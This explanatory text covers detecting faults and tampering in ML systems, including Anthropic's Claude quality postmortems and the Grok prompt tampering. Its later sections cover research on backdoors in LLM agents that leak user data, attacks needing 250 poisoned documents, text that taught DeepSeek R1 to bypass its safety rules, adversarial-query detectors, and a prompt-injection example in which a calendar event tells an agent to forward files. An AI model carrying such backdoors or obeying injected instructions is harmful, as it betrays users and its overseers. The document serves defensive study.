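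| Wrong setting on one type of server | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters; obvious errors in program code | 2 September |
| New code for choosing words exposed a hidden fault | 26 August | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users noticed first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. The routing fault was then sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that accepted much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two. By then the complaints had become persistent enough for Anthropic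 to open an investigation.

The routing was also "sticky", so once the wrong server had handled a request, it usually handled the follow-up messages too. Some people therefore had one bad answer after another while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports contradicted each other. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

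The fault in choosing words had a longer history. A language model gives every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, a probability and draws one from the likely candidates. Anthropic's software did some of this arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and some with more precise 32-bit numbers, so different steps could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token could be dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, unaware that it had also been hiding an error in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and switching on debugging tools could change its behaviour.

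Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed these faults. The tests were noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the decline look random. Diagnosis was still incomplete after the first repairs. Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults on 9 September, and three days later Anthropic added that the second had also affected Opus 3.

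Afterwards, Anthropic developed tests that better separate working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use. It added a check for unexpected characters before each release and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports.

### How an average hides a severe fault

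Anthropic did not publish how much worse the answers to misrouted requests were. If the right servers answered 80% of test questions correctly and the wrong ones 40%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average by 0.32 percentage points (0.008 × 40), to 79.68%.

The number of test questions needed to detect a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is approximately

$$n\approx 7.84\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

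in each arm of the comparison, for example before and after a change. The factor 7.84 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, which corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For the average over all servers, the top of the fraction is about 0.32, so $n$ is 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0032², or about 245,000. If engineers compare a faulty server directly with a sound one, it is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.4², or about 20.

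| Comparison | Correct answers | Test questions per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Whole service, 0.8% of requests misrouted | 80% against 79.68% | about 245,000 |
| Whole service, 16% misrouted | 80% against 73.6% | about 680 |
| Sound server against faulty server | 80% against 40% | about 20 |

The number of questions needed to detect a fault in the average is inversely proportional to the square of the share of requests it affects. If a fault affects half as many requests, detecting it takes four times as many questions.

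Programming tasks are expensive to use as test questions. A public tracker that gave Claude Code 50 tasks a day cost $100 to $150 a day, or $2 to $3 per task, according to its creator on Hacker News. At that price, detecting the 0.8% fault in the average would cost about a million dollars or more for the two arms, while the direct comparison would cost around $100.

The tracker's author also conceded that the daily results were too uncertain to be very useful and that weekly totals were more sensitive. With a true success rate of 80%, the 95% range is about 11 points either way for a day's 50 tasks and about four for a week's 350. But weekly totals can also dilute the effect of a short fault. An Anthropic engineer wrote in another Hacker News discussion that the company had introduced a fault in Claude Code on 26 January 2026 and removed it on 28 January. A weekly average would have mixed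 those days with four or five good ones. A co-author of the benchmark behind the tracker recommended running 300 tasks, repeated five or ten times a day.

A less demanding remedy is to record the server, software version and user group for every request and test, and to calculate the success rate for each combination. This makes severe local faults easy to find, but mild ones still require many test questions. Ten types of server, five versions and four user groups make 200 combinations. Even with a Bonferroni correction for 200 comparisons, about 50 questions per combination, or about 10,000 in all, are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 40%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% in one combination would take about 2,800 questions per combination, or more than half a million in all.

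It also works only for distinctions that someone thought to record, and Anthropic's worst fault in 2026 depended on how long a user had been away.

### Three product changes in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a second wave of complaints to the software around the models. Anthropic confirmed that its servers and API were unaffected, so questions sent straight to the model would have given normal results.

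On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. At high effort, the program sometimes took so long that it seemed frozen. Internal tests had detected slightly worse results at medium effort, but Anthropic accepted this in exchange for faster answers and misjudged how much users would mind. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

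On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce processing when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, so the model carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw the model forget things, repeat itself and make odd decisions. The system also had to process more input afresh because of the missing text, which Anthropic believes used up people's usage limits faster than expected.

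The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

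On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's *system prompt*, the instructions sent with every request. It limited the text between steps to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Someone with access could also make such a change deliberately and without permission.

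If that drop means three percentage points from a starting rate of 80%, reliably detecting it takes about 2,900 tasks per arm. Running the same tasks with and without the instruction could reduce that number, because hard and easy tasks would then affect both arms equally. But adding tasks of the wrong kind wouldn't help. Short problems, for example, can't reveal harm that builds up over a long session.

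Users again noticed the problems first. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced them. The three changes affected different people at different times, and together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have. It promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to measure the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make answers worse will reach users gradually, after a longer trial period.

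### How far to trust user reports

User reports were the earliest warning in both cases, as they often are. Underwood (2021) told a conference of reliability engineers that the public detects many incidents first because model quality is hard to monitor. Chen and colleagues found that people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Those people included engineers as well as customers. Nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap.

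People's reports of generative-AI incidents were also less likely to be false alarms (6.6%) than those raised by monitors (11.0%). But these were only the reports that somebody had entered in an incident database, so ordinary complaints on social media probably include a higher share of false alarms.

The argument about Claude in spring 2026 shows how hard such complaints are to interpret. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reported that Stella Laurenzo of AMD had analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that the model was reasoning less deeply than before. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied under the name bcherny that one recent change had only hidden the reasoning from view. Other users cited falling benchmark scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the scores came from different sets of tasks and differed little where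 the sets overlapped. After the postmortem, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints had been grounded in real problems. That doesn't make every explanation correct. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", as The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes, and OpenAI denied making significant changes.

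Complaints become much more informative when the system records which server produced each answer. Suppose a service gives a million answers a day and users mark 5,000 of them (0.5%) as bad. If a server that handles 0.8% of requests develops a fault and users mark 5% of its answers as bad, the daily total rises to 5,360, a 7% increase that a holiday or a critical news story could also cause. Complaints about that server alone rise tenfold, from 40 to 400.

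Engineers can calculate those rates without reading any conversations, but they often need to read some to find the cause. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may look at users' exchanges with Claude, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025 these rules kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. A program can count stray Thai characters in English answers without anyone reading them, but it is harder to write one that detects when a model has lost its earlier reasoning. In 2026, Anthropic credited its eventual diagnosis to people who had sent feedback from within Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples.

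## Can tampering with training data, stored data or model files be found?

The faults in Anthropic's systems were accidents, so nobody had tried to hide them. Someone who tampers with a system can choose a change that the owner's tests will miss. A fraudster might add bad examples to a bank's training data before the bank receives it, an employee might edit the stored data, and an intruder might replace the finished model.

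### Checking whether a file has changed

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one label among 100 million payments changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. The bank computes the hash when it accepts a dataset, stores it separately, and computes it again before each training run. Comparing the two hashes reveals even the smallest edit, which a statistical test can miss, and doesn't raise a false alarm when payments change because of a holiday.

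An attacker who can replace both the file and the stored hash can defeat the check. A *digital signature* prevents this. The person who approves the file signs its hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, an attacker can't create a valid signature for the altered file.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the US and abroad published joint guidance on such measures, *AI Data Security*. Its main recommendations include signing trusted revisions and recording the data's *provenance*, meaning where it came from, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025). Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026) adds storage that nobody can overwrite, a log of every filter and edit applied to the data, and approval by more than one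 person before a new model is used. The servers should also compare the hash of the running model with that of the approved one. This doesn't work during training, because the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare with.

None of these measures shows that the data were good on arrival. If a fraudster's payments enter the bank's files labelled as genuine, their hash will match at every later check. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the first of the guidance's ten steps is to verify that sources use reliable and accurate data, which no hash can do. If a supplier later turns out to be dishonest, the bank can use provenance records to find which models were trained on that supplier's data.

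Instructions need the same protection as data and weights. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Its replies to unrelated posts began to include claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and users noticed the same day. xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Requiring a second person's signature before the servers loaded any prompt would have blocked the change, unless the person who made it could also switch off that check. Users might have taken much longer to notice a less conspicuous change, such as an instruction that affected only a few requests.

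### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Ordinary test data don't contain the trigger that sets off a backdoor. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) point out that a poisoned model therefore looks normal to anyone who monitors its overall accuracy.

Labelling live cases helps only a little in finding a backdoor. Suppose a gang has planted one in a bank's fraud model and each day sends 20 payments with the trigger among the bank's 10,000. The model passes all 20, which raises its error rate by 0.2 percentage points. A daily random sample of 200 payments will include one with the trigger about every two and a half days, and it will look like any other missed fraud to the investigator.

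A poisoned model can look like an improvement. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) on records of completed tasks. Some of the records taught the agent to leak the user's data when a trigger appeared. In one customer-service test, training raised the share of tasks completed from 23% to 44%, and the agent leaked data every time it met the trigger. The researchers then rewarded another poisoned agent for completing clean tasks. Its success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time, because leaking data had never stopped the agent from finishing a task and so had never reduced its reward.

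### Finding poisoned examples through the model's internal numbers

A neural network turns each input into a list of internal numbers and computes its answer from them. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to some X-rays of patients with pneumonia and labels them "normal". The network learns to call healthy lungs normal because of how they look and the poisoned images normal because of the trigger, so the internal numbers for the two groups tend to differ even though the answer is the same.

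Tran, Li and Madry proposed a way to use this difference in 2018, called *spectral signatures*:

1. Train the model on the suspect data, and record the internal numbers $a_i$ of every example with a given label.
2. Subtract their average, $\bar a$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most, known as the top singular direction.
4. Give each example the score $s_i=\big((a_i-\bar a)\cdot v\big)^2$.
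5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

Suppose that along $v$ the clean examples lie near 0 and the poisoned ones near 10. If 5% are poisoned, the average is 0.5, so a typical clean example scores about 0.25 and a poisoned one about 90. But if half are poisoned, the average is 5 and both kinds score about 25. The method works only when the poisoned examples are a minority of their class.

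*Activation clustering*, also from 2018, uses the same internal numbers. It compresses them to about ten per example, splits each class into the two groups that fit best, and flags the smaller group as poisoned if it is much smaller than the other. It needs this size comparison because the algorithm always produces two groups, even when a class is clean.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, combined the two methods. Each image's fused score is the average of its spectral rank within its class (from 0 to 1) and its clustering flag, which is 1 if the image belongs to a group that makes up at most 35% of the class and 0 otherwise. Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of two public image collections, 4,708 small chest X-rays and 50,000 photographs of everyday objects, and trained five models at each rate. AUROC here is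 the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one.

| Images | Poisoned, whole set | Poisoned, target class | Backdoor works | Spectral AUROC | Found by clustering | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
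| Objects | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| Objects | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| Objects | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

The fused score was nearly perfect on the X-rays, mostly because of clustering. In the one X-ray run that Tamang reports in detail, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images and flagged no clean ones. Requiring both methods to agree before flagging an image found only 145 of the 235.

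The spectral method scored lower on the X-rays mostly because Tamang ranks images within each class, so even a class without any poison has a top 10%. A method that ranked every poisoned image above every clean one in its class would still get only 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900, almost exactly the spectral method's scores. The spectral method therefore ranked images well within each class, but the clustering flag was needed to identify which class to check.

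Both methods failed on the everyday objects when 10% of the data was poisoned, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. The objects come in ten equal classes, so when a tenth of the whole set is poisoned and given the same label, half the examples with that label are poisoned. This is above the 35% limit, which probably explains why clustering flagged nothing. Tamang has no explanation for the spectral failure, but it may have happened because, by the arithmetic above, clean and poisoned examples get equal scores when half the class is poisoned. An attacker would need to control a large share of the data to exploit this.

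The number of false alarms also varied widely between runs. On clean photographs of objects, clustering flagged nothing in three of the five runs but 1,731 and 1,499 images in the other two. The runs differed only in the random starting point of the training.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

A careful person might notice the poisoned images in Tamang's experiment, because they had a plain white square as the trigger and wrong labels. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker alters images slightly and keeps their correct labels. Han and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images.

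Han and colleagues tested several defences against four clean-label backdoor attacks, which succeeded 90% to 94% of the time in undefended models. Activation clustering reduced one attack's success rate to 4% but left the other three at 89% to 94%. A newer method reduced all four rates to 10% or less, but it discarded so much clean data that the model's accuracy fell from about 95% to between 46% and 55%.

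Their own method, SAGE, starts from 22 images that an expert has checked, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two confirmed poisons. Every other image gets a weighted vote from these 22:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity between two images as measured with a separately trained network, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes an image if the result is at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 would get 2/22, or 0.09. To reach 0.5, the two poisons must carry, on average, ten times the weight of a clean image.

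Against attacks meant to make the model misjudge one chosen image, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and removed fewer than 1,000 of the 50,000 images in total. It did less well against the four backdoors, which still worked 13% to 46% of the time. SAGE also needs two confirmed poisoned images. The researchers knew which images were poisoned in their experiments, but a real defender would first have to find two, which trained annotators usually fail to do.

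### How few documents are enough

Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text that anyone can add to. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with random text, so that a poisoned model would write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

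The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have had to write about 155,000 documents of the same length.

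Random inspection is unlikely to find so few poisoned documents. If the documents in that training text average 1,000 tokens, there are 260 million of them, and someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Automatic filters can check all the text, but they have to be extremely accurate. If a filter removes a share $r$ of the poisoned text, and the attack needs $N$ tokens to get through, the attacker has to supply $N/(1-r)$ tokens. Banerjee and Aarne put $N$ at about 287,000, assuming 1,150 tokens per document. With a filter that removes 99.9% of the poisoned text, the attacker must supply about 287 million. Documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, which raises both figures by almost half.

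| Share of poison removed | Documents needed | Tokens at 1,150 each | Tokens at 1,680 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 420,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 42 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 288 million | 420 million |

Banerjee and Aarne apply this to a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, where 287 million poisoned tokens would be only 0.00029% of the data. The filter would still make the attack a thousand times more work, because the attacker would need 250,000 poisoned documents instead of 250, and that many similar documents are easier to notice. But the calculation assumes that every poisoned document has the same chance of getting through. An attacker who finds a kind of document that the filter never catches would again need only 250. If the filter also wrongly removed 1% of the clean text, it would discard a trillion tokens of it, and only about 0.03%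 of everything discarded would be poison.

Existing filters can be far weaker than that. Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety-screening models over training records that they had poisoned directly, and the models caught between 0% and 7.8% of them. Even with the best of these filters, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get through would only have to write about 271. That model also flagged 52% of the clean records in the same test, apparently because they contained addresses and card numbers.

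It is unclear how widely the figure of 250 applies. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and 100 trillion tokens is almost 400 times as much text as the study used. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. But when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests of data-leaking agents, 80 poisoned records out of about 4,000 had almost no effect, while 100 made the backdoor work 97% of the time.

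At least one such attack has reached a released model. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that DeepSeek's R1 model learned from that text how to bypass its safety rules.

### Systems that keep learning from what they receive

Spam and malware filters have to be retrained often because the messages and programs they target keep changing. Each retraining gives attackers a new chance to corrupt the training data. If spammers get ordinary business words into messages that a filter learns as spam, the filter will start to block legitimate mail.

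In 2008, Nelson and colleagues proposed a rule for spam filters, *reject on negative impact*, that tests new messages before the filter is trained on them. The operator trains one copy of the filter with the new batch and one without it, tests both on messages with trusted labels, and rejects the batch if it makes the filter worse by more than a set tolerance. A patient attacker can stay below that tolerance. If it were half a percentage point of accuracy, daily batches that each lowered accuracy by 0.3 points would all pass, and after 20 days accuracy would be six points lower. Comparing the newest version with one from a month ago would expose the decline. Neither comparison would catch a backdoor, because the trusted messages don't contain the trigger.

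In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) disguised malicious programs as harmless ones and added them to a malware detector's training data with the label "harmless". These files were enough to damage the detector when they made up 2.85% of the data.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files detected | 94.7% | 86.0% |
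| Harmless files wrongly flagged | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| AUROC | 0.992 | 0.992 |

False alarms fell and AUROC barely changed, so an operator who watched only those measures would have missed the damage. The detector still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as well as before, but its threshold had moved from 0.60 to 0.79. A lower threshold would probably have recovered much of the loss. Performance stayed stable when the researchers gave the same files their correct labels, so the wrong labels caused the damage.

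As a defence, the researchers trained three models on separate data to examine different aspects of each incoming file, and accepted a file only if all three agreed. This stopped 95.6% of the most heavily disguised files and kept 84.5% of the clean data. At that rate, a detector that receives 100,000 clean files a day would have to discard or recheck 15,500 of them. The model that examined a file's structure stopped 94.2% of the heavily disguised files by itself, so the other two added little. Heavily disguised files also did less damage than lightly disguised ones, lowering detection to 93.1% rather than 86.0%. The researchers describe the lightly disguised files as easy to detect, but the 95.6% figure does not cover them.

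Poisoning can spread from one AI agent to another in a similar way. Developers often let a strong model browse websites and then train a smaller one on the record of what it did. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in some of the pages. The strong model followed them, and the smaller model learned to do the same, although the attacker never touched the training files. The best of the four screening models caught 69% of the 1,242 poisoned records from the web test. That left about 380, more than the 225 that had been enough to make the backdoor work in an earlier test.

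### Scanning a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so they have to test the model itself. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, did this for models that write code. A poisoned model of this kind inserts a security flaw into the code it writes, for example by switching off the check that a website is genuine.

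Their scanner, CodeScan, does not need to know the trigger. It relies on the fact that a poisoned model, once it has written the first token of the planted code, tends to continue with the rest even when the trigger is absent:

1. The defender names a type of flaw and supplies 20 harmless, unfinished programs in which it could occur.
2. The scanner adds the same token to the end of each program and lets the model continue.
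3. It compares the 20 continuations by structure, ignoring details such as variable names. If they have little in common, it tries the next token in the vocabulary.
4. If many share a structure, another language model checks that code for the named flaw. If the flaw is there, the scanner reports the model as poisoned.

The last step is necessary because untampered code is repetitive too. For instance, many models will list the months of the year after the word "month".

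Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, most of them with about 7 billion weights. It achieved an average F1 score of about 0.98 and took about an hour per model. It wrongly flagged 7.4% of clean models, or about two of 27. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. If the rate were 7.4% and one downloaded model in 1,000 were poisoned, CodeScan would raise about 74 false alarms for every poisoned model it found, so a flagged model needs a second check before anyone discards it.

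Attackers who know about the scanner could try to evade it by poisoning less of the training data. Yan and colleagues tested this, and CodeScan found the planted code even at poisoning rates too low for the attack to work reliably. They also planted three versions of the same flaw in one model. CodeScan found two and missed the third, which seldom appeared even when the trigger was present.

Banerjee and Aarne, however, argue that testing a model only through its outputs is unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. This is compatible with CodeScan, whose defender already knows what kind of flaw to look for. A model that passes the scan could still contain a different kind of flaw.

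Detection remains difficult even with access to a model's weights. Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning has changed the weights. It caught every triggered task but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in one test and all of them in another. They had calibrated it on different data from what the agent encountered in use, so ordinary tasks looked abnormal.

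### Documents that a model looks up

Many language-model services search a collection of documents for each question and pass the results to the model. Boisvert and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers poisoned such collections or an agent's stored memory. These attacks don't change the model file, so its hash still matches and scanning the file doesn't reveal them.

Suppose a bank's assistant answers staff questions from 5,000 policy documents, and someone alters the one on refunds. A test of 200 questions, each drawing on one document at random, has about a 4% chance of including the altered document. Comparing every document's hash with that of the approved version each night would reveal the edit by morning, but it would not detect a document that was already false when the bank added it.

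Repair is much easier than with poisoned training data, because the bank can delete the document without retraining the model. If the bank has also recorded which documents the system used for each answer, it can find the staff who received the false advice. A document may also contain instructions that the model follows, and the bank then has to recognise the manipulation while the system is answering.

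## Can manipulated inputs be recognised while the system is running?

An attacker who can't reach a bank's training data or model files can still choose what to send to the running model. A thief with a stolen card might keep the amounts small and use ordinary shops, so that each payment looks genuine on its own and the fraud model lets it through.

A drift test is unlikely to detect them either. Twenty such payments among 10,000 can change the share of payments below any amount by at most 0.2 percentage points. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing 10,000 old payments with 10,000 new ones raises an alert only if that share differs by at least 1.9 points at some amount.

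An attacker can alter a picture so that the model's answer changes but a person notices no difference. Researchers measure the alteration as a distance, $\epsilon$, and one common test lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Some researchers hoped that these adversarial pictures would differ from natural ones in some hidden statistical way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties believed to be intrinsic to adversarial inputs are not in fact intrinsic to them.

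### Why a strong detector implies a strong classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting a manipulated picture is not much easier than classifying it correctly, even though the detector only has to refuse to answer. In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust for a picture $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

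From any such detector, one can build a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ without the option to reject. It handles an input $\hat x$ in three steps:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives there.
3. If there is no such input, choose a label at random.

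Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to produce $\hat x$. The search must find something, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. Any input $x'$ that the search finds also satisfies

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

and within $\epsilon$ of $x$ the detector gives either the right label or none. The label that comes back is therefore right.

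The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer of the two codewords.

This classifier is useless in practice because the search is too large. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each value can change by up to four steps in either direction, there are $9^{3072}$ pictures to try, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Tramèr considers even a cleverer search intractable for a neural network.

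The theorem is still useful for checking claims. The construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. A claim to detect attacks at distance $\epsilon$ should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly at $\epsilon/2$, a task for which researchers have a much longer record of what works. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. For example, the claim that one detector kept 75% accuracy under attack at a distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, but the best one available had 30%.

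Most of those claims rested on tests against a fixed set of attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors. The mathematically proven robustness figures agree with the theorem. One detector had a proven accuracy of 37% at a distance of 8/255, and one classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% at half that distance.

The reverse construction also works. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. This requires the same infeasible search, and the detector will reject some unaltered pictures.

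The theorem concerns the worst possible alteration within a set distance, so a detector that fails this standard may still stop attackers who use standard tools. Detectors generally do worse against attackers who know about them. The proof also does not cover some attacks, such as a printed patch placed in the scene, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy the inequality above.

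### Looking for attacks across many requests

An attacker who can't see inside a model often has to send it thousands of slightly different versions of one picture and observe the answers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for these series of similar pictures instead of judging each picture by itself.

One monitor keeps a history of each account's queries. A neural network reduces every picture to 256 numbers that barely change if the picture is slightly rotated or shifted. For each new query, the monitor finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from that account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service can close the account. Two standard attacks set off 288 and 6,377 detections on average before they succeeded, so an attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands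 of accounts.

The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. That rate is high if every flag leads to a ban, because a customer who sends 1,000 harmless pictures can expect one false flag. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares queries from all accounts, using hashes instead of a neural network. Changing one pixel completely changes a hash of the whole picture, so Blacklight rounds the colour values coarsely, then computes a separate hash for every run of, say, 20 neighbouring values. For a small picture this gives about 3,000 hashes, of which it keeps 50 as a *fingerprint*. A slight alteration to the picture leaves most of these 50 unchanged, so Blacklight flags any query that shares more than 25 with an earlier one.

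In tests on four image datasets, Blacklight flagged four of five kinds of attack after two to seven queries on average, and the fifth after 19 to 48. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. When the service refused every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts.

Fingerprints need little storage. Each takes 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need less than 2 GB, and the operator can delete the fingerprints every day or two. Keeping the pictures would take far more space and, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out, could put users' privacy at risk. Hashes are hard to turn back into a picture, but matching fingerprints still reveal that two people sent the same picture.

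False alarms are a bigger problem, because honest users also send near-copies. A security camera, for example, produces thousands of almost identical frames. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check, which looks at how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores form a pattern that camera frames should not produce. In the paper's tests, the two checks together found all the attacks and had a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier method. Blacklight's rate was under 0.1%, but it was measured on collections of mostly unrelated photographs, where near-copies are rare.

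Adjusting the threshold cannot remove this difficulty. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that limiting false positives also limits the share of attack queries such a monitor can detect. In their experiments, which used up to a million images, detecting more attack queries always meant flagging more ordinary ones. A bank would face the same trade-off, because commuters who buy the same ticket every morning produce legitimate transactions that look alike.

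The damage from a false alarm depends on the response. Li and colleagues prefer refusing the flagged query to closing the account, so an honest user flagged by mistake loses only one answer. No monitor of this kind can detect an adversarial input that someone prepared elsewhere and sent only once.

### Instructions hidden in text

A language-model agent reads emails, web pages and database records on a user's behalf. In a *prompt injection*, someone puts instructions into that material, hoping the model will follow them. For example, the description of a calendar event might contain an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the event as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts are commands.

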